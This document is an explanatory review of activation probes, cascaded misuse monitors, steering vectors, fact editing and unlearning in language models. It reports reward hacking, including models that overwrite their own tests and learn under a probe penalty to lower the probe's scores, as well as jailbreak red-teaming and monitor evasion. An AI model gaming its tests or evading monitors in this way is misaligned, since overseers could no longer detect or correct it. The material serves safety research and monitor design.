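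A linear probe that covers $L$ layers of $d$ numbers each needs about $2Ld$ operations per token, one multiplication and one addition for each number. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026) calculate about 377,000 operations for 46 layers of 4,096 numbers each. A separate classifier with 4 billion parameters needs about 8 billion operations per token, roughly 21,000 times as many.

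The probe also has to fit into the software that serves the model, which adds some delay. In *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse*, Alfano, Stein and colleagues (2026) measured this for a probe on Beam, a large language model from Reflection AI, running on four graphics cards with 64 simultaneous users. When the probe shared one of those cards, output fell by 4.8% and the median wait for the first token rose from 288 to 385 milliseconds. Giving the probe a fifth card cut the loss to 0.6%, but that is a lot of extra hardware for one monitor.

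A probe also works only on the model whose activations it was trained on, and only someone with access to that model's activations can run it. A business that pays to use another company's chatbot usually can't add one.

### From token scores to an alarm

A monitor gives every token a score, combines the scores into one number for the whole text, and raises an alarm if that number exceeds a threshold. Combining the scores, called *pooling*, is hard to get right for long texts. For a linear probe, token $j$ has the score $s_j = w\cdot x_j + b$, and the simplest pooling rule averages the scores of all $n$ tokens.

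Averaging token scores fails when the harmful part is short. If someone puts a 200-token request inside 900,000 tokens of harmless code, the request gets only 0.02% of the weight in the average. Taking the highest score instead avoids this, but a longer text has more chances to contain a misleading token. If each harmless token independently had a one-in-ten-million chance of exceeding the threshold, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off a false alarm about 9% of the time. Real tokens aren't independent, but false alarms still tend to become more common as texts get longer.

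Most practical rules are a compromise between the two. One takes the highest value of a moving average, $m_j = \alpha s_j + (1-\alpha)m_{j-1}$, so a single odd token has less effect. An attention probe learns how much weight each token deserves. Kramár and colleagues combined attention with a sliding window:

$$\bar{v}_t = \frac{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j v_j}{\sum_{j=t-w+1}^{t} \alpha_j}, \qquad \text{score} = \max_t \bar{v}_t$$

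Here $v_j$ is the score of token $j$ and $\alpha_j$ is its weight, both computed from the activations. The window length $w$ is normally 10 tokens. A short harmful passage can fill a window even in a long text, but a single token rarely dominates the window.

They tested these rules on requests for help with cyberattacks, using activations from Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash. They trained most of the probes on short prompts and multi-turn conversations. They then tested the probes on very long prompts, made by adding whole code repositories to harmful and harmless requests. The last column of the table shows false alarms on harmless conversations about computer security.

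| Classifier | Long attacks missed | Harmless long prompts flagged | Harmless security conversations flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average | 99.1% | 0.5% | 8.2% |
| Linear probe, highest moving average | 1.7% | 13.6% | 75.4% |
| Attention probe, whole prompt | 87.9% | 0.0% | 3.3% |
| Attention probe, best window | 3.0% | 1.2% | 11.5% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 4.9% |
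| Gemini 2.5 Flash, prompted to classify | 6.1% | 0.7% | 19.7% |

The averaging probe missed almost every long attack. The moving average caught nearly all of them but also flagged three quarters of the harmless security conversations, which would make it useless to computer security professionals. The window probe avoided both problems without any long training examples. Adding long examples to an attention probe's training data also worked, but made training 22 times as expensive because the activations for so many tokens didn't fit in the processors' memory.

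Kramár and colleagues set the threshold by minimising a weighted error that counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as much as a missed attack. On their test data, this error was 2.0% for Gemini 2.5 Flash, 2.6% for the window probe, 3.7% for the smaller Flash Lite and 6.2% for the averaging probe. The window probe therefore nearly matched Gemini 2.5 Flash while using a tiny fraction of the compute.

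### Sending doubtful cases to a language model

A *cascade* uses the cheap probe for the easy cases and the expensive classifier for the rest. With two thresholds, $\tau_1 < \tau_2$, the rule for a text with score $s$ is

$$\text{verdict} = \begin{cases} \text{harmless} & \text{if } s \le \tau_1 \\ \text{the language model's verdict} & \text{if } \tau_1 < s < \tau_2 \\ \text{harmful} & \text{if } s \ge \tau_2 \end{cases}$$

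The probe costs almost nothing to run, so the total cost is roughly that of running the language model on the texts in the middle band. When Kramár and colleagues sent 8% of cases to Gemini 2.5 Flash, the cascade made fewer weighted errors than either the probe or the language model alone, although the margins of error were wide and overlapped.

A cascade can do better than its language model only if the probe is right in some cases where the language model is wrong. Cunningham and colleagues found signs of this when they ranked about 7,000 attempted jailbreaks by each classifier's harmfulness score. The probe's ranking agreed less with that of a fine-tuned language model than the rankings of two fine-tuned language models agreed with each other. Averaging the probe's score with a language model's also stopped more attacks than averaging the scores of two language models. The probe apparently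 detects something that the text classifiers miss, though nobody has established what.

Google's findings informed the probes that now run on public versions of Gemini. The figures above come from test sets, not live traffic, so they don't measure how often the deployed probes are right.

### Anthropic's two-stage system

Anthropic's monitor checks the chatbot's answers for help with chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. It scores each answer while the chatbot is writing it, so that the system can stop partway through. This complicates training, because each label describes a whole exchange. If two exchanges start with the same harmless paragraph and only one becomes harmful, ordinary training would push the probe towards a 50% probability of harm throughout the shared paragraph.

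Cunningham and colleagues solve this by giving each position $t$ its own weight in the training loss:

$$w_t = \frac{e^{\bar{z}_t/T}}{\sum_{t'} e^{\bar{z}_{t'}/T}}$$

where $\bar{z}_t$ is the probe's average score over the latest 16 tokens and $T$ controls how strongly the weights favour high scores. Positions with low scores get almost no weight, so the probe can treat the opening paragraph as harmless without a penalty. A confident alarm in a harmless exchange gets a large weight and a heavy penalty. In tests on recorded jailbreaks, the averaging and the weighting each reduced the number of successful attacks, and the combination worked best. Using every layer of the model also worked better than using only some of them.

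In the finished system, the probe passes suspicious exchanges to a fine-tuned version of Claude Haiku 4.5, a small language model. The final score for those exchanges is

$$z_{\text{final}} = 0.55\,z_{\text{probe}} + 0.45\,z_{\text{classifier}}$$

so the probe never blocks an exchange by itself but still has slightly more influence than the language model on the final score.

Anthropic ran this system on real traffic to Claude Sonnet 4.5 during December 2025 in a shadow deployment, scoring exchanges without acting on the results. The probe escalated about 5.5% of traffic, and the whole system flagged 0.05%. The system used about a fortieth of the computation of a single language-model classifier that checks every exchange. An earlier cascade, built from two language models and no probe, flagged slightly less traffic (0.036%) but needed about eight times as much computation as the system with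 the probe. The clearest benefit of the probe is therefore the reduction in computation.

Anthropic also paid people to attack the system in search of a universal jailbreak, a single strategy that would get detailed answers to eight forbidden questions. In an estimated 1,736 hours and about 198,000 attempts, they found one serious weakness, defined as an attack that got answers to more than five of the questions in at least half the detail an unprotected model would give. No attack got answers to all eight. Attackers had found 13 such weaknesses in Anthropic's previous generation of classifiers in 695,000 attempts, which is equivalent to between three and four in 198,000. Finding one instead of three or four is encouraging, but the difference is too small to show that the new system is harder to break.

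### A probe for agents on long tasks

Reflection AI's probe, described in November 2026, monitors a model working as an agent that runs commands and reads the results. A harmful request may come many steps into an otherwise normal job, and the model may refuse it and continue the job. Alfano and colleagues wanted a probe that would raise an alarm at the harmful step and turn the alarm off once the model was behaving well again.

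A language model divided each conversation into chunks, such as one request or one action, and labelled each chunk as harmful or harmless. The probe learned from over a million of these labels. For each token, it compresses the 5,120 activations at one layer to 64 numbers and feeds them to a small recurrent network, which carries a summary of the conversation from one token to the next. The whole probe has about 350,000 weights. In a matched comparison, probes trained on one label per conversation were much worse at locating the harmful chunks, although slightly better at recognising which conversations contained harm.

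The table compares the finished probe with Kimi K3, a general-purpose language model that read the text and scored each chunk. The researchers set the thresholds so that each monitor would flag at most 5%, or at most 1%, of the harmless conversations in their validation data.

| Test result | Probe | Kimi K3 |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful chunks caught, 5% setting | 93.1% | 72.7% |
| Harmless chunks flagged, 5% setting | 10.8% | 7.2% |
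| Harmful conversations caught, 5% setting | 94.1% | 92.6% |
| Harmful chunks caught, 1% setting | 65.0% | 27.7% |
| Harmful conversations caught, 1% setting | 80.2% | 64.9% |

At the 5% setting, the probe was far better at finding the harmful chunks but only slightly better at identifying which conversations contained any. It also flagged more harmless chunks. Its advantage was larger at the stricter setting.

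The probe also had an advantage in this comparison because it was trained on a million labels made in the same way as the test labels, while Kimi K3 had only a written policy and one attempt per chunk. The result shows that a specialised probe can beat a general model that has had no training for the task, but not that activations are a better source of information than text. Testing that would require a text classifier fine-tuned on the same labels. When Anthropic made this kind of comparison on its recorded jailbreaks, its probe almost matched the fine-tuned Haiku classifier.

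Alfano and colleagues tested the probe on held-out conversations, recorded attacks and a benchmark of serving speed. Unlike the systems from Google and Anthropic, the probe has proved useful only in tests.

### What happens when harm is rare

A 93% catch rate with a 5% false positive rate sounds good, but whether it is good enough depends on how much of the traffic is harmful. If a share $\pi$ of exchanges is harmful, the monitor catches a share $t$ of those, and its false positive rate is $f$, then the share of alarms that are correct is

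$$\frac{\pi t}{\pi t + (1-\pi) f}$$

If 100 exchanges in a million are harmful, a monitor that catches 93% of them raises 93 correct alarms. At a false positive rate of 5%, it also raises about 50,000 false alarms, so only about one alarm in 540 is correct. At a rate of 0.1%, it raises about 1,000 false alarms, and about one alarm in 12 is correct.

Lowering a monitor's false positive rate usually lowers its catch rate too. When Reflection AI moved its probe from the 5% false positive setting to the 1% setting, the share of harmful chunks it caught fell from 93.1% to 65.0%. A catch rate therefore means little without the false positive rate at the same threshold.

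False positive rates also depend on which harmless conversations the researchers choose. Reflection AI set its thresholds using deliberately difficult harmless conversations. On 3,217 harmless coding sessions from real users, the threshold set for a 5% false positive rate flagged only 0.56%, or about 5,600 false alarms per million sessions. Kimi K3 flagged 0.03% of the same sessions, but it classified each session as a whole, while the probe checked every token.

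The example shows why companies use cascades. Blocking 50,000 innocent users or having people review all their conversations would be unacceptable, but a second classifier can check that many exchanges with fairly little compute. At Anthropic's rates, a million exchanges would lead to about 55,000 escalations and 500 final flags. If 100 of the million exchanges were harmful, at least 400 of the final flags would still be wrong.

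### Personal data, invented facts and cheating

Probes can detect things other than misuse. Rakuten, a Japanese technology company, uses them to find names, addresses, phone numbers and email addresses in messages to its AI agents, so it can remove them before further processing. Goodfire's *Deploying Interpretability to Production with Rakuten* describes the project. Goodfire sells interpretability products, so it has a commercial interest in the results.

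For privacy reasons, the developers trained the probes on artificial messages and tested them on real ones. The probes use the activations of a smaller model, Llama 3.1 8B, rather than those of Rakuten's main model. The smaller model has to process each message separately, which takes extra computation. Even so, the system cost between a tenth and a five-hundredth as much as prompting larger language models that did about equally well. It scored 96% on F1, a measure that combines the share of personal data found with the share of alarms that are correct. Llama 3.1 8B scored 51% when prompted to do the same job.

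The best probes used sparse-autoencoder features and, contrary to most earlier comparisons, generalized from artificial to real messages better than probes on raw activations did. But a still smaller text model that the developers had fine-tuned for the task found as much of the personal data or more, depending on how strictly they counted a match. Goodfire concedes that fine-tuning is the better choice in some settings, but argues that a company can add new probes later without retraining a model or disturbing the existing detectors. That is a good reason to use probes when a company has dozens of things to detect, but a weak one when it only wants to remove personal data.

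Probes could also target invented facts. Alfano and colleagues compare their design with a 2025 linear probe by Obeso and colleagues, which looks for made-up entities in long answers as the model writes them. Such a probe could be especially useful because a made-up name can look like a real one, so a monitor that reads only the text might have to look up every name.

Goodfire's *Models know when they're reward hacking* (2026) studies a different fault, in which a model gets a high score on a task without doing what the developer wanted, for instance by stealing the answers. Goodfire reports reward hacking in 50% to 96% of attempts by three open models on three benchmarks for agents, including cases such as copying a remembered solution when the instructions said to solve the problem independently. The researchers found a direction that accompanies reward hacking by subtracting the average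 activations for one set of simple artificial code examples from those for another. In ordinary text, the direction responds strongly to passages about gaming a measurement, such as one about manufacturers who design computers to do well on speed tests.

According to Goodfire, probes catch cases that monitors of a model's written reasoning miss. That would make probes a useful addition, but the reasoning monitors may also catch cases that probes miss. To choose between them, a developer needs to compare their catch rates at the same false positive rate. The high rate of reward hacking also makes detection look easier than it would be where reward hacking is rarer. If half of all attempts are reward hacking, a monitor with a 93% catch rate and a 5% false positive rate will be correct in about 95% of the cases it flags.

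OpenAI uses probes to monitor AI agents inside the company. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists them as the first layer of its system, followed by a model that reviews the activity, an agent that investigates it, a further automated investigation and a human response. The probes check every token the model produces, according to the post *Rogue AI agents*. OpenAI is also investigating activation monitoring as an alternative to reading a model's written reasoning, according to a company statement quoted in *Astra is hard to monitor*.

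### New inputs, persistent attackers and wrong labels

Real traffic differs from training data in more than prompt length, and no classifier in the Google tests was best on every kind of input. The averaging probe missed 14% of short attacks, but 70% when the researchers applied publicly known jailbreaks to the same requests. The window probe missed only 2% of the jailbroken requests, but when a language model rewrote attacks as stories, the window probe missed 42% and Gemini 2.5 Flash missed 21%.

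Reflection AI's probe did worse on conversations from real deployments than on the company's artificial ones, catching fewer of the harmful conversations (92.5% against 97.8%) and flagging more of the harmless ones (6.9% against 2.5%). On single requests that weren't part of a long task, the language-model monitors did better than the probe at low false positive rates. A company that deploys a probe therefore needs to check its thresholds on its own recent traffic, and again when the traffic changes.

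Attackers make monitoring harder by changing their methods in response to the monitor. Alfano and colleagues replayed attacks that had succeeded against Beam and found that the probe would have reduced the attack success rate from 8.27% to 0.56%. But the attacker had never faced the probe, so it had no chance to adjust. It still had at least one unflagged success for 16 of the 88 harmful behaviours tested, which matters because an attacker who can keep trying needs only one method that works. Kramár and colleagues say that their techniques do not significantly reduce the success of adaptive attacks.

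Anthropic's red-teaming is better evidence because people attacked the working system and could learn from its responses. Attackers with more skill or better tools might still succeed. The paid participants had also failed to find a jailbreak that got detailed answers to all the questions from the earlier cascade, which had no probe, but experts outside that programme found universal jailbreaks with considerable effort and automated tools.

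Wrong labels affect both a probe's training and its test results. Reflection AI used a language model to label chunks of conversations. When the researchers read chunks of harmful conversations that the probe had flagged but the model had labelled harmless, many seemed harmful, so the true false positive rate may be lower than the reported one. Harm that both the labelling model and the probe miss is harder to notice, because the test counts it as a correct decision. The labelling model also left doubtful chunks unlabelled, and the researchers excluded these from the test, which probably made it easier than monitoring real traffic.

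### Using a probe as a penalty during training

If a probe can detect bad behaviour, a developer might use it to penalise that behaviour during training. *Designing Effective Monitor-Based Interventions for Mitigating Reward Hacking During RL* (Wong, Engels and Nanda, 2026) tests this approach on Qwen3-4B, a small language model that learned to solve programming problems by trial and error. A loophole let the model replace the tests for its program with tests it wrote itself. The researchers lowered the model's reward whenever a probe trained on other examples of reward hacking flagged its behaviour.

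Most runs still ended in reward hacking, and the models solved slightly fewer problems honestly than before training. At first they settled on kinds of cheating that the probe already missed. Later their activations changed, so the probe gave the same cheating a lower score. The training procedure had no access to the probe's weights or gradients, so the penalty alone was enough to cause this change.

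The probe's accuracy before training was a poor predictor of how well it would prevent reward hacking. Wong and colleagues simulated monitors that were right 70% or 90% of the time and made their mistakes at random. These prevented reward hacking as well as or better than real monitors of equal or higher accuracy. A real probe's mistakes follow a pattern that a model can learn to exploit during training, which it can't do with random mistakes. Language models used as judges had the same weakness. When a judge supplied the penalty, the share of cheating answers with an explanation after the code rose from 5% to 29%, and judges were slightly more likely to miss cheating in such answers.

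A probe trained on cheating from three earlier runs of the same task did much better. No model ended up reward hacking, either in reruns of those three or in seven new runs. In the new runs, the activations still shifted enough to lower the probe's scores by an average of 0.32 on a scale from 0 to 1, so the probe was becoming less reliable even while training seemed to be going well. A developer who has used a probe as a penalty should test it again on known examples of the behaviour before relying on it to monitor the finished model.

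### Whether detection counts as interpretability

None of the misuse monitors explains why a model gave a harmful answer. If interpretability means finding out how a model arrives at its outputs, these probes hardly qualify. They are classifiers that take activations as input because this requires little compute, and a company could replace them with text classifiers if those came to require less. Some of the best probe designs are also hard to understand. Kramár and colleagues had an automated system write and test about 2,500 designs, and its later programs contained comments about obscure ideas such as "Holographic Attention".

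The monitors do depend on a finding from interpretability research, that a simple classifier can recover useful information from a model's activations. Anthropic's results suggest that some of this information complements what a text classifier picks up. The monitors also have practical effects, stopping a conversation or prompting a person to investigate. They are a practical success for a method that came from interpretability, mainly because they save so much money, but they are not evidence that anyone understands how the models work.

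An explanation would still help the people who maintain a monitor, because a probe that has learned a shortcut, such as the question marks in Google DeepMind's training data, may work well until the traffic changes. Goodfire argues that sparse-autoencoder features can help developers check for such shortcuts. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) tested detectors made from individual neurons, chosen by what activates them and what they add to the model's output. These detected harmful text better than keyword search, but usually less well than classifiers trained on labelled examples. A developer can use the more accurate classifier to raise alarms and the more readable detector to investigate what might be setting them off.

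## Steering and editing a language model

A probe only reads a model's activations, whereas steering changes them and editing changes the model's weights. To be worth using, steering or editing has to offer some advantage over fine-tuning and over an ordinary prompt, which anyone can write quickly.

### Computing a direction and adding it

Suppose a developer wants a chatbot to write more formally. They collect some formal texts and some informal ones, run the model on both sets, and save the activations at one layer. The steering direction is the difference between the two averages:

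$$d = \frac{1}{|H^+|}\sum_{h\in H^+} h \;-\; \frac{1}{|H^-|}\sum_{h\in H^-} h$$

Here $H^+$ holds the activations for the formal texts and $H^-$ those for the informal ones. Whatever the two sets have in common cancels out, but any difference besides formality remains, so if most of the formal texts are contracts, the direction will partly represent law.

The software then rescales $d$ to length 1. While the chatbot writes, it changes the activations at the chosen layer, for every token, to

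$$h' = h + \alpha d$$

This raises the activations' component along $d$ by $\alpha$, the strength, and leaves the rest unchanged. Suppose that component averages 1 for informal text and 5 for formal text. A strength of 0.5 will hardly change the writing, while a strength of 4 raises the component of a typical informal activation to the formal average. A strength of 40 gives the later layers input far outside the range they processed in training, and the writing is likely to deteriorate.

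*AxBench* (Wu, Arora and colleagues, 2025) measured this trade-off. With every steering method tested, the model's responses became less relevant to the user's instructions as the steering strength increased. When steering was applied at later layers, the intended concept generally became more prominent with increasing strength, but at earlier layers it faded after an initial rise.

### Steering against prompting and fine-tuning

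AxBench tests whether a method can make a model work a given concept, such as the Golden Gate Bridge, into its answers to unrelated instructions. Wu and colleagues used 500 concepts and two sizes of Google's Gemma 2, with 2 billion and 9 billion parameters, and steered each at two layers. For most methods they supplied up to 144 training examples per concept. A language model then rated each response from 0 to 2 for the presence of the concept ($c$), relevance to the instruction ($r$) and fluency ($f$). The overall score is the harmonic mean:

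$$S = \frac{3}{1/c + 1/r + 1/f}$$

The combined score is 0 if any of the three ratings is 0. A fluent answer that never mentions the bridge therefore scores 0, and so does an essay about the bridge that doesn't answer the question.

The table gives the steering scores averaged over the two layers, and the AUC for a separate task, detecting whether a text contains the concept.

| Method | Steering, 2B model | Steering, 9B model | Detection AUC |
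|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt | 0.71 | 1.07 | 0.929 |
| LoReFT (trained change to activations) | 0.71 | 0.77 | – |
| Full fine-tuning, 20 concepts only | 0.68 | – | – |
| LoRA (fine-tuning with few extra weights) | 0.64 | 0.59 | – |
| ReFT-r1 (direction trained to detect and steer) | 0.57 | 0.52 | 0.938 |
| Difference between averages | 0.24 | 0.24 | 0.942 |
| Sparse autoencoder | 0.16 | 0.17 | 0.695 |
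| Direction from a linear probe | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.940 |

Prompting did best overall, even though Wu and colleagues chose the best of 14 strengths for each steering method and concept and did not tune prompting this way. The larger model followed prompts much better than the smaller one, while the scores for steering directions barely changed. Two model sizes are weak evidence for a trend, but these results give no reason to expect steering to catch up with prompting in larger models.

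Wu and colleagues count LoReFT as fine-tuning, but it trains a small intervention on the activations and leaves the model's weights unchanged. Orgad and colleagues say that findings from interpretability inspired this family of methods. Training a change to the activations to produce the desired output can therefore work about as well as other fine-tuning, although the directions that took little compute to find did badly.

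A direction that detects a concept well can still be poor for steering. The probe's direction detected the concept about as well as the difference between averages did, but scored less than half as high on steering. One likely reason is that a probe is trained to separate the two sets as cleanly as possible, so its direction may reflect a small side effect of the concept rather than the main change in the activations.

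In *Steering LLMs?*, Jørgensen and Hansen (2026) argue that AxBench was unfair to sparse autoencoders (SAEs). They used a supervised procedure to choose and label SAE features, which brought SAEs close to LoRA's score on the benchmark. This large improvement suggests that poor feature labels caused much of the earlier failure, as Wu and colleagues had suspected. But LoRA scored well below prompting on the larger model. Supervised selection also requires labelled examples, which SAEs were supposed to make unnecessary.

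AxBench is also limited because its task favors prompts, since asking for a concept is the easiest way to get a model to mention it. It does not test whether a change persists when a user tries to override it, or whether steering can suppress a habit that instructions fail to stop. Wu and colleagues cite one result of the second kind, by Karvonen and colleagues (2024), who used SAEs to stop models from writing regular expressions (a notation for text patterns) in code. No other method they tested gave more control without doing more harm to the model's other abilities.

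### Inputs on which steering backfires

A steering direction with a good average effect can still fail on many individual inputs. In *Understanding (Un)Reliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, Braun, Eickhoff and colleagues (2025) computed directions from seven styles of prompt. All seven changed the model's behaviour as intended on average, but the effect varied greatly between inputs and was often the opposite. No style was clearly better than the others.

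Much of the variation depends on the behaviour that someone wants to change. In a related thesis, Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, examined 36 sets of two-choice questions about a chatbot's behaviour and personality. He compared each training pair's difference in activations, $\delta_i$, with the steering direction:

$$\cos(\delta_i, d) = \frac{\delta_i\cdot d}{\|\delta_i\|\,\|d\|}$$

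Steering was more reliable when these values were high, meaning that the pairs differed in nearly the same direction. When the pairs differed in many directions, their average matched few of them. Steering also worked better when the two sets of activations were well separated along $d$. A developer can compute both measures from the training examples and drop an unpromising behaviour before building anything. Braun also cites earlier work in which some behaviours could not be steered at all and steering directions worked less well once the prompts changed.

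*Predicting Where Steering Vectors Succeed* (2026) sorts steering failures by cause. The most common kind, 30% to 90% of failures depending on the model and task, occurs when a prompt's activations point away from the steering direction. Another 10% to 27% occur at layers where small changes to the activations have large and erratic effects, so steering achieves almost nothing. The paper attributes the first kind to missing knowledge in the model rather than a fault in the method. That may be right, but steering still fails to change the behaviour as a developer needs.

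### Persona vectors during training

Steering has a more distinctive use during training. Fine-tuning on a narrow set of examples can change a model's general character, for instance by making it flatter users. A persona vector is a steering direction for such a trait. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) explains that software can build one from a plain-language description of the trait, again by subtracting averages, and then pick the layer where steering has the strongest effect.

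Developers can use the vector in three ways. They can monitor activations along it, subtract it from a finished model to suppress the trait, or add it during fine-tuning to limit how much of the trait the model learns. If the training examples contain flattery, for example, training normally shifts the model towards flattery to fit them. When the vector already supplies that shift, the weights don't need to change as much in that direction. The developers then remove the vector, and the finished model should have learned the task with less of the trait.

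Prompting the finished model not to flatter can't undo what fine-tuning did to the weights. Preventive steering is more fairly compared with removing bad examples from the training data, as Kowal and colleagues did using directions for traits such as "evil". Filtering makes sense when a minority of examples cause the problem, but preventive steering has more to offer when the useful examples themselves cause the trait, because deleting them would defeat the purpose of the training.

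### How ROME rewrites a fact

Steering affects every token while it is switched on. Correcting a single fact requires a narrower tool, and the best known is ROME (rank-one model editing), which Meng and colleagues introduced in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022). ROME edits one of the middle-layer feed-forward blocks they had identified by causal tracing, changing only the weight matrix $W$ that produces the block's output.

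The method treats $W$ as a memory that turns a key into a value. Suppose a developer wants the model to place the Space Needle in Paris. The software first records the input to $W$ at the last token of "Space Needle", which becomes the key $k_*$. It then uses gradient descent to find an output, $v_*$, that makes the model complete the sentence with "Paris". Finally, it changes the matrix so that the key produces the new value:

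$$\hat{W} = W + \frac{(v_* - Wk_*)\,(C^{-1}k_*)^\top}{k_*^\top C^{-1}k_*}$$

Multiplying $\hat{W}$ by $k_*$ gives exactly $v_*$. The matrix $C$ summarises the keys that occur in ordinary text and is used to limit the change in directions that many other subjects use. The added term is small for keys unlike $k_*$. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) applies the same steps to Mamba, a non-transformer language model.

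A good edit also has to hold when someone rephrases the question, and it should leave facts about similar subjects unchanged. If an edit places one Seattle landmark in Paris, the model should still place the others in Seattle. In Meng and colleagues' tests on GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, ordinary fine-tuning always inserted the new fact, but the model then got nearly 90% of the questions about similar subjects wrong. ROME did well on both rephrased questions and similar subjects, while every other method they tested failed on at least one.

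### Where a fact is and where to edit it

Meng and colleagues found that edits worked best, on average, in the places that causal tracing had picked out, and took this to confirm that the model stores its facts there. In *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023) tested whether edits to individual facts also work best where tracing locates those facts. They traced 652 facts in GPT-J and found many that appeared to lie outside layers 4 to 9, where ROME and its successors make their edits. They then edited each fact at several layers and measured the rise in the new answer's probability as a fraction of the largest possible rise.

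Tracing results did little to predict whether editing a fact at a given layer would succeed. The correlation between how strongly tracing placed a fact at a layer and how well an edit there worked was −0.13 at layer 6, the usual choice for ROME, and close to zero at most other layers. The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing results raised this to 94.8%.

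These figures need careful reading because ROME succeeded at almost every layer. Its average score was 99% at layer 6 and above 96% at every other layer tested except the last, so there was little variation for tracing results to explain. But if nearly any layer works, a developer doesn't need to trace the fact before editing it. Hase and colleagues also designed an editing task to resemble tracing as closely as possible. Tracing results were somewhat related to success on that task, but always editing the same early-to-middle layer still worked better than using tracing to choose the layer.

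A successful edit is therefore poor evidence about where the model stored the original fact. Since every block adds to a running total, a strong enough addition at one layer can probably override information that enters at another. ROME needed the idea from interpretability research that feed-forward blocks act as memories, but it did not need the tracing.

### After a thousand edits

A company that kept its model up to date by editing it would soon accumulate thousands of edits. In *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) made 10,000 edits to Llama 3 8B, one after another, with MEMIT and AlphaEdit, two successors to ROME. Both methods failed after about 2,000 edits, when the model lost the edited facts and its general language ability. Making all 10,000 edits in one batch still worked.

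A batch edit looks for a single change $\Delta$ to the original weights $W_0$ that minimises

$$\lambda_1\|(W_0+\Delta)K - V\|^2 + \lambda_2\|(W_0+\Delta)K_0 - V_0\|^2$$

The first term favors weights that map the new keys $K$ to the new values $V$, and the second favors weights that still map the old keys $K_0$ to the old values $V_0$. Sequential methods apply each new edit to weights that earlier edits have already changed. Liu and colleagues prove that the worst-case change to the weights then grows in proportion to the number of edits, or logarithmically if the method protects earlier edits. They derive a sequential update that, at every step, gives the same weights as applying all the edits so far to the original model in one batch, apart from rounding errors.

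Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Spectral Characterization and Mitigation of Sequential Knowledge Editing Collapse*, trace the damage to the directions that a weight matrix amplifies most. General ability depends heavily on these directions, and repeated edits gradually disrupt them. Their method protects these directions and preserved much of the models' ability in tests of up to 20,000 edits. Collapse is therefore not inevitable, but developers have to test for the right kinds of damage.

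The usual tests of editing can miss severe damage. Anand (2026), in *Sequential knowledge editing breaks a model's ability to tell good evidence*, made 1,000 edits with five combinations of model and method. In three of them, the model's score fell to chance on MMLU, a multiple-choice exam covering many subjects, while the edits still appeared completely successful. One of the three used LoRA with aggressive settings, so fine-tuning can also cause this damage.

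Anand also tested the models on unedited facts, giving them one correct, one outdated and one deliberately misleading document for each question.

| Qwen 2.5 7B after 1,000 edits | MMLU | Correct answers with conflicting documents |
|---|---|---|
| Unedited | 62.8% | 59.2% |
| LoRA, gentle settings | 62.8% | 47.1% |
| MEMIT | 60.5% | 45.4% |
| AlphaEdit | 27.5% | 2.9% |

The gentle LoRA edits left the exam score unchanged but made the model considerably worse at choosing between documents. In a related test, random changes of the same size to the same layers did almost none of this harm. The loss is probably smaller in normal use, because real searches seldom return such evenly matched documents. Even so, edits can make the simple baseline for correcting facts, putting an up-to-date document in the prompt, less effective.

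There is little sign that companies edit facts this way in their products. Orgad and colleagues call targeted internal repairs one of the field's most actionable results, but say they are "not yet fully practical". They add that most interpretability methods require open weights and specialist knowledge, and that people outside the field rarely adopt them when something simpler is available.

### Single neurons and unlearning

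Sparse autoencoders became popular because single neurons seemed to respond to too many unrelated things to be useful. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, November 2026), from the Anthropic Fellows programme, challenges that view by looking at what each neuron adds to the model's output as well as what activates it. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B activates on questions about both the password-cracking tool John the Ripper and the author of the fourth Gospel. The inputs are unrelated, but the neuron adds the token "John" in both cases. In the sampled cases, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once about 1% of the time or less.

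A neuron always adds a multiple of the same vector, so that vector can be used as a steering direction. In the second part of their study, Shone and Dunlap found that neurons steered models about as well as trained methods, without any training or labelled examples, although they were usually less accurate than trained classifiers at detection. The steering result is useful to anyone who already wants to steer a model, because it removes most of the preparation. It doesn't answer AxBench's challenge, because prompting had beaten the trained steering directions that neurons only roughly match.

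The neurons also show why deleting specific knowledge is hard. Making a model get a fact wrong usually required changing many neurons, and most of them represented related concepts that other facts may also depend on. For example, removing the "John" neuron to suppress knowledge of the password cracker John the Ripper would also affect what the model knows about the Gospel of John.

Unlearning methods train a finished model further to try to delete a whole area of knowledge, such as how to carry out cyberattacks. Developers usually judge these methods by how far the model's score falls on an exam in that subject. Shone and Dunlap examined public models that had gone through unlearning for cybersecurity, and concluded that most of the methods they tested seem to hide the knowledge rather than remove it. According to 凤凰网's *Anthropic拆穿AI假遗忘* (2026), a Chinese news report on the study, 14 of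 23 such models still gave the correct answer the highest probability on most of the questions they had answered correctly before unlearning. This result doesn't establish that the other nine had lost the knowledge.

A low exam score is therefore not enough evidence that a model is safe to release with open weights. Hiding dangerous knowledge has some value when a company runs the model itself and controls access, but the company should treat this as one more safeguard, like a refusal, and keep its monitors running.

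SAEs have not solved the problem of removing dangerous knowledge from language models. Researchers at MATS, a training programme in AI safety, suppressed biology-related SAE features in two small Gemma models. Suppressing single features made the models fail some questions about dangerous biology, with few side effects elsewhere. Suppressing several at once covered more topics, but the side effects were at least as large as those of an existing unlearning method. Anthropic's *Alignment Science Blog* describes an alternative from July 2026 that confines dangerous knowledge to particular modules, which a developer can then switch off. This has to be done during the original training, so it can't help with models that already exist.

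### Jobs that suit an internal change

A prompt is the sensible first choice for changing topic, tone or format, and fine-tuning is the second if there are plenty of examples. A document in the prompt is the better way to supply a fact that may soon change again. ROME-style editing makes most sense for a few lasting corrections to a model that has no access to documents, provided someone checks the model's general abilities afterwards.

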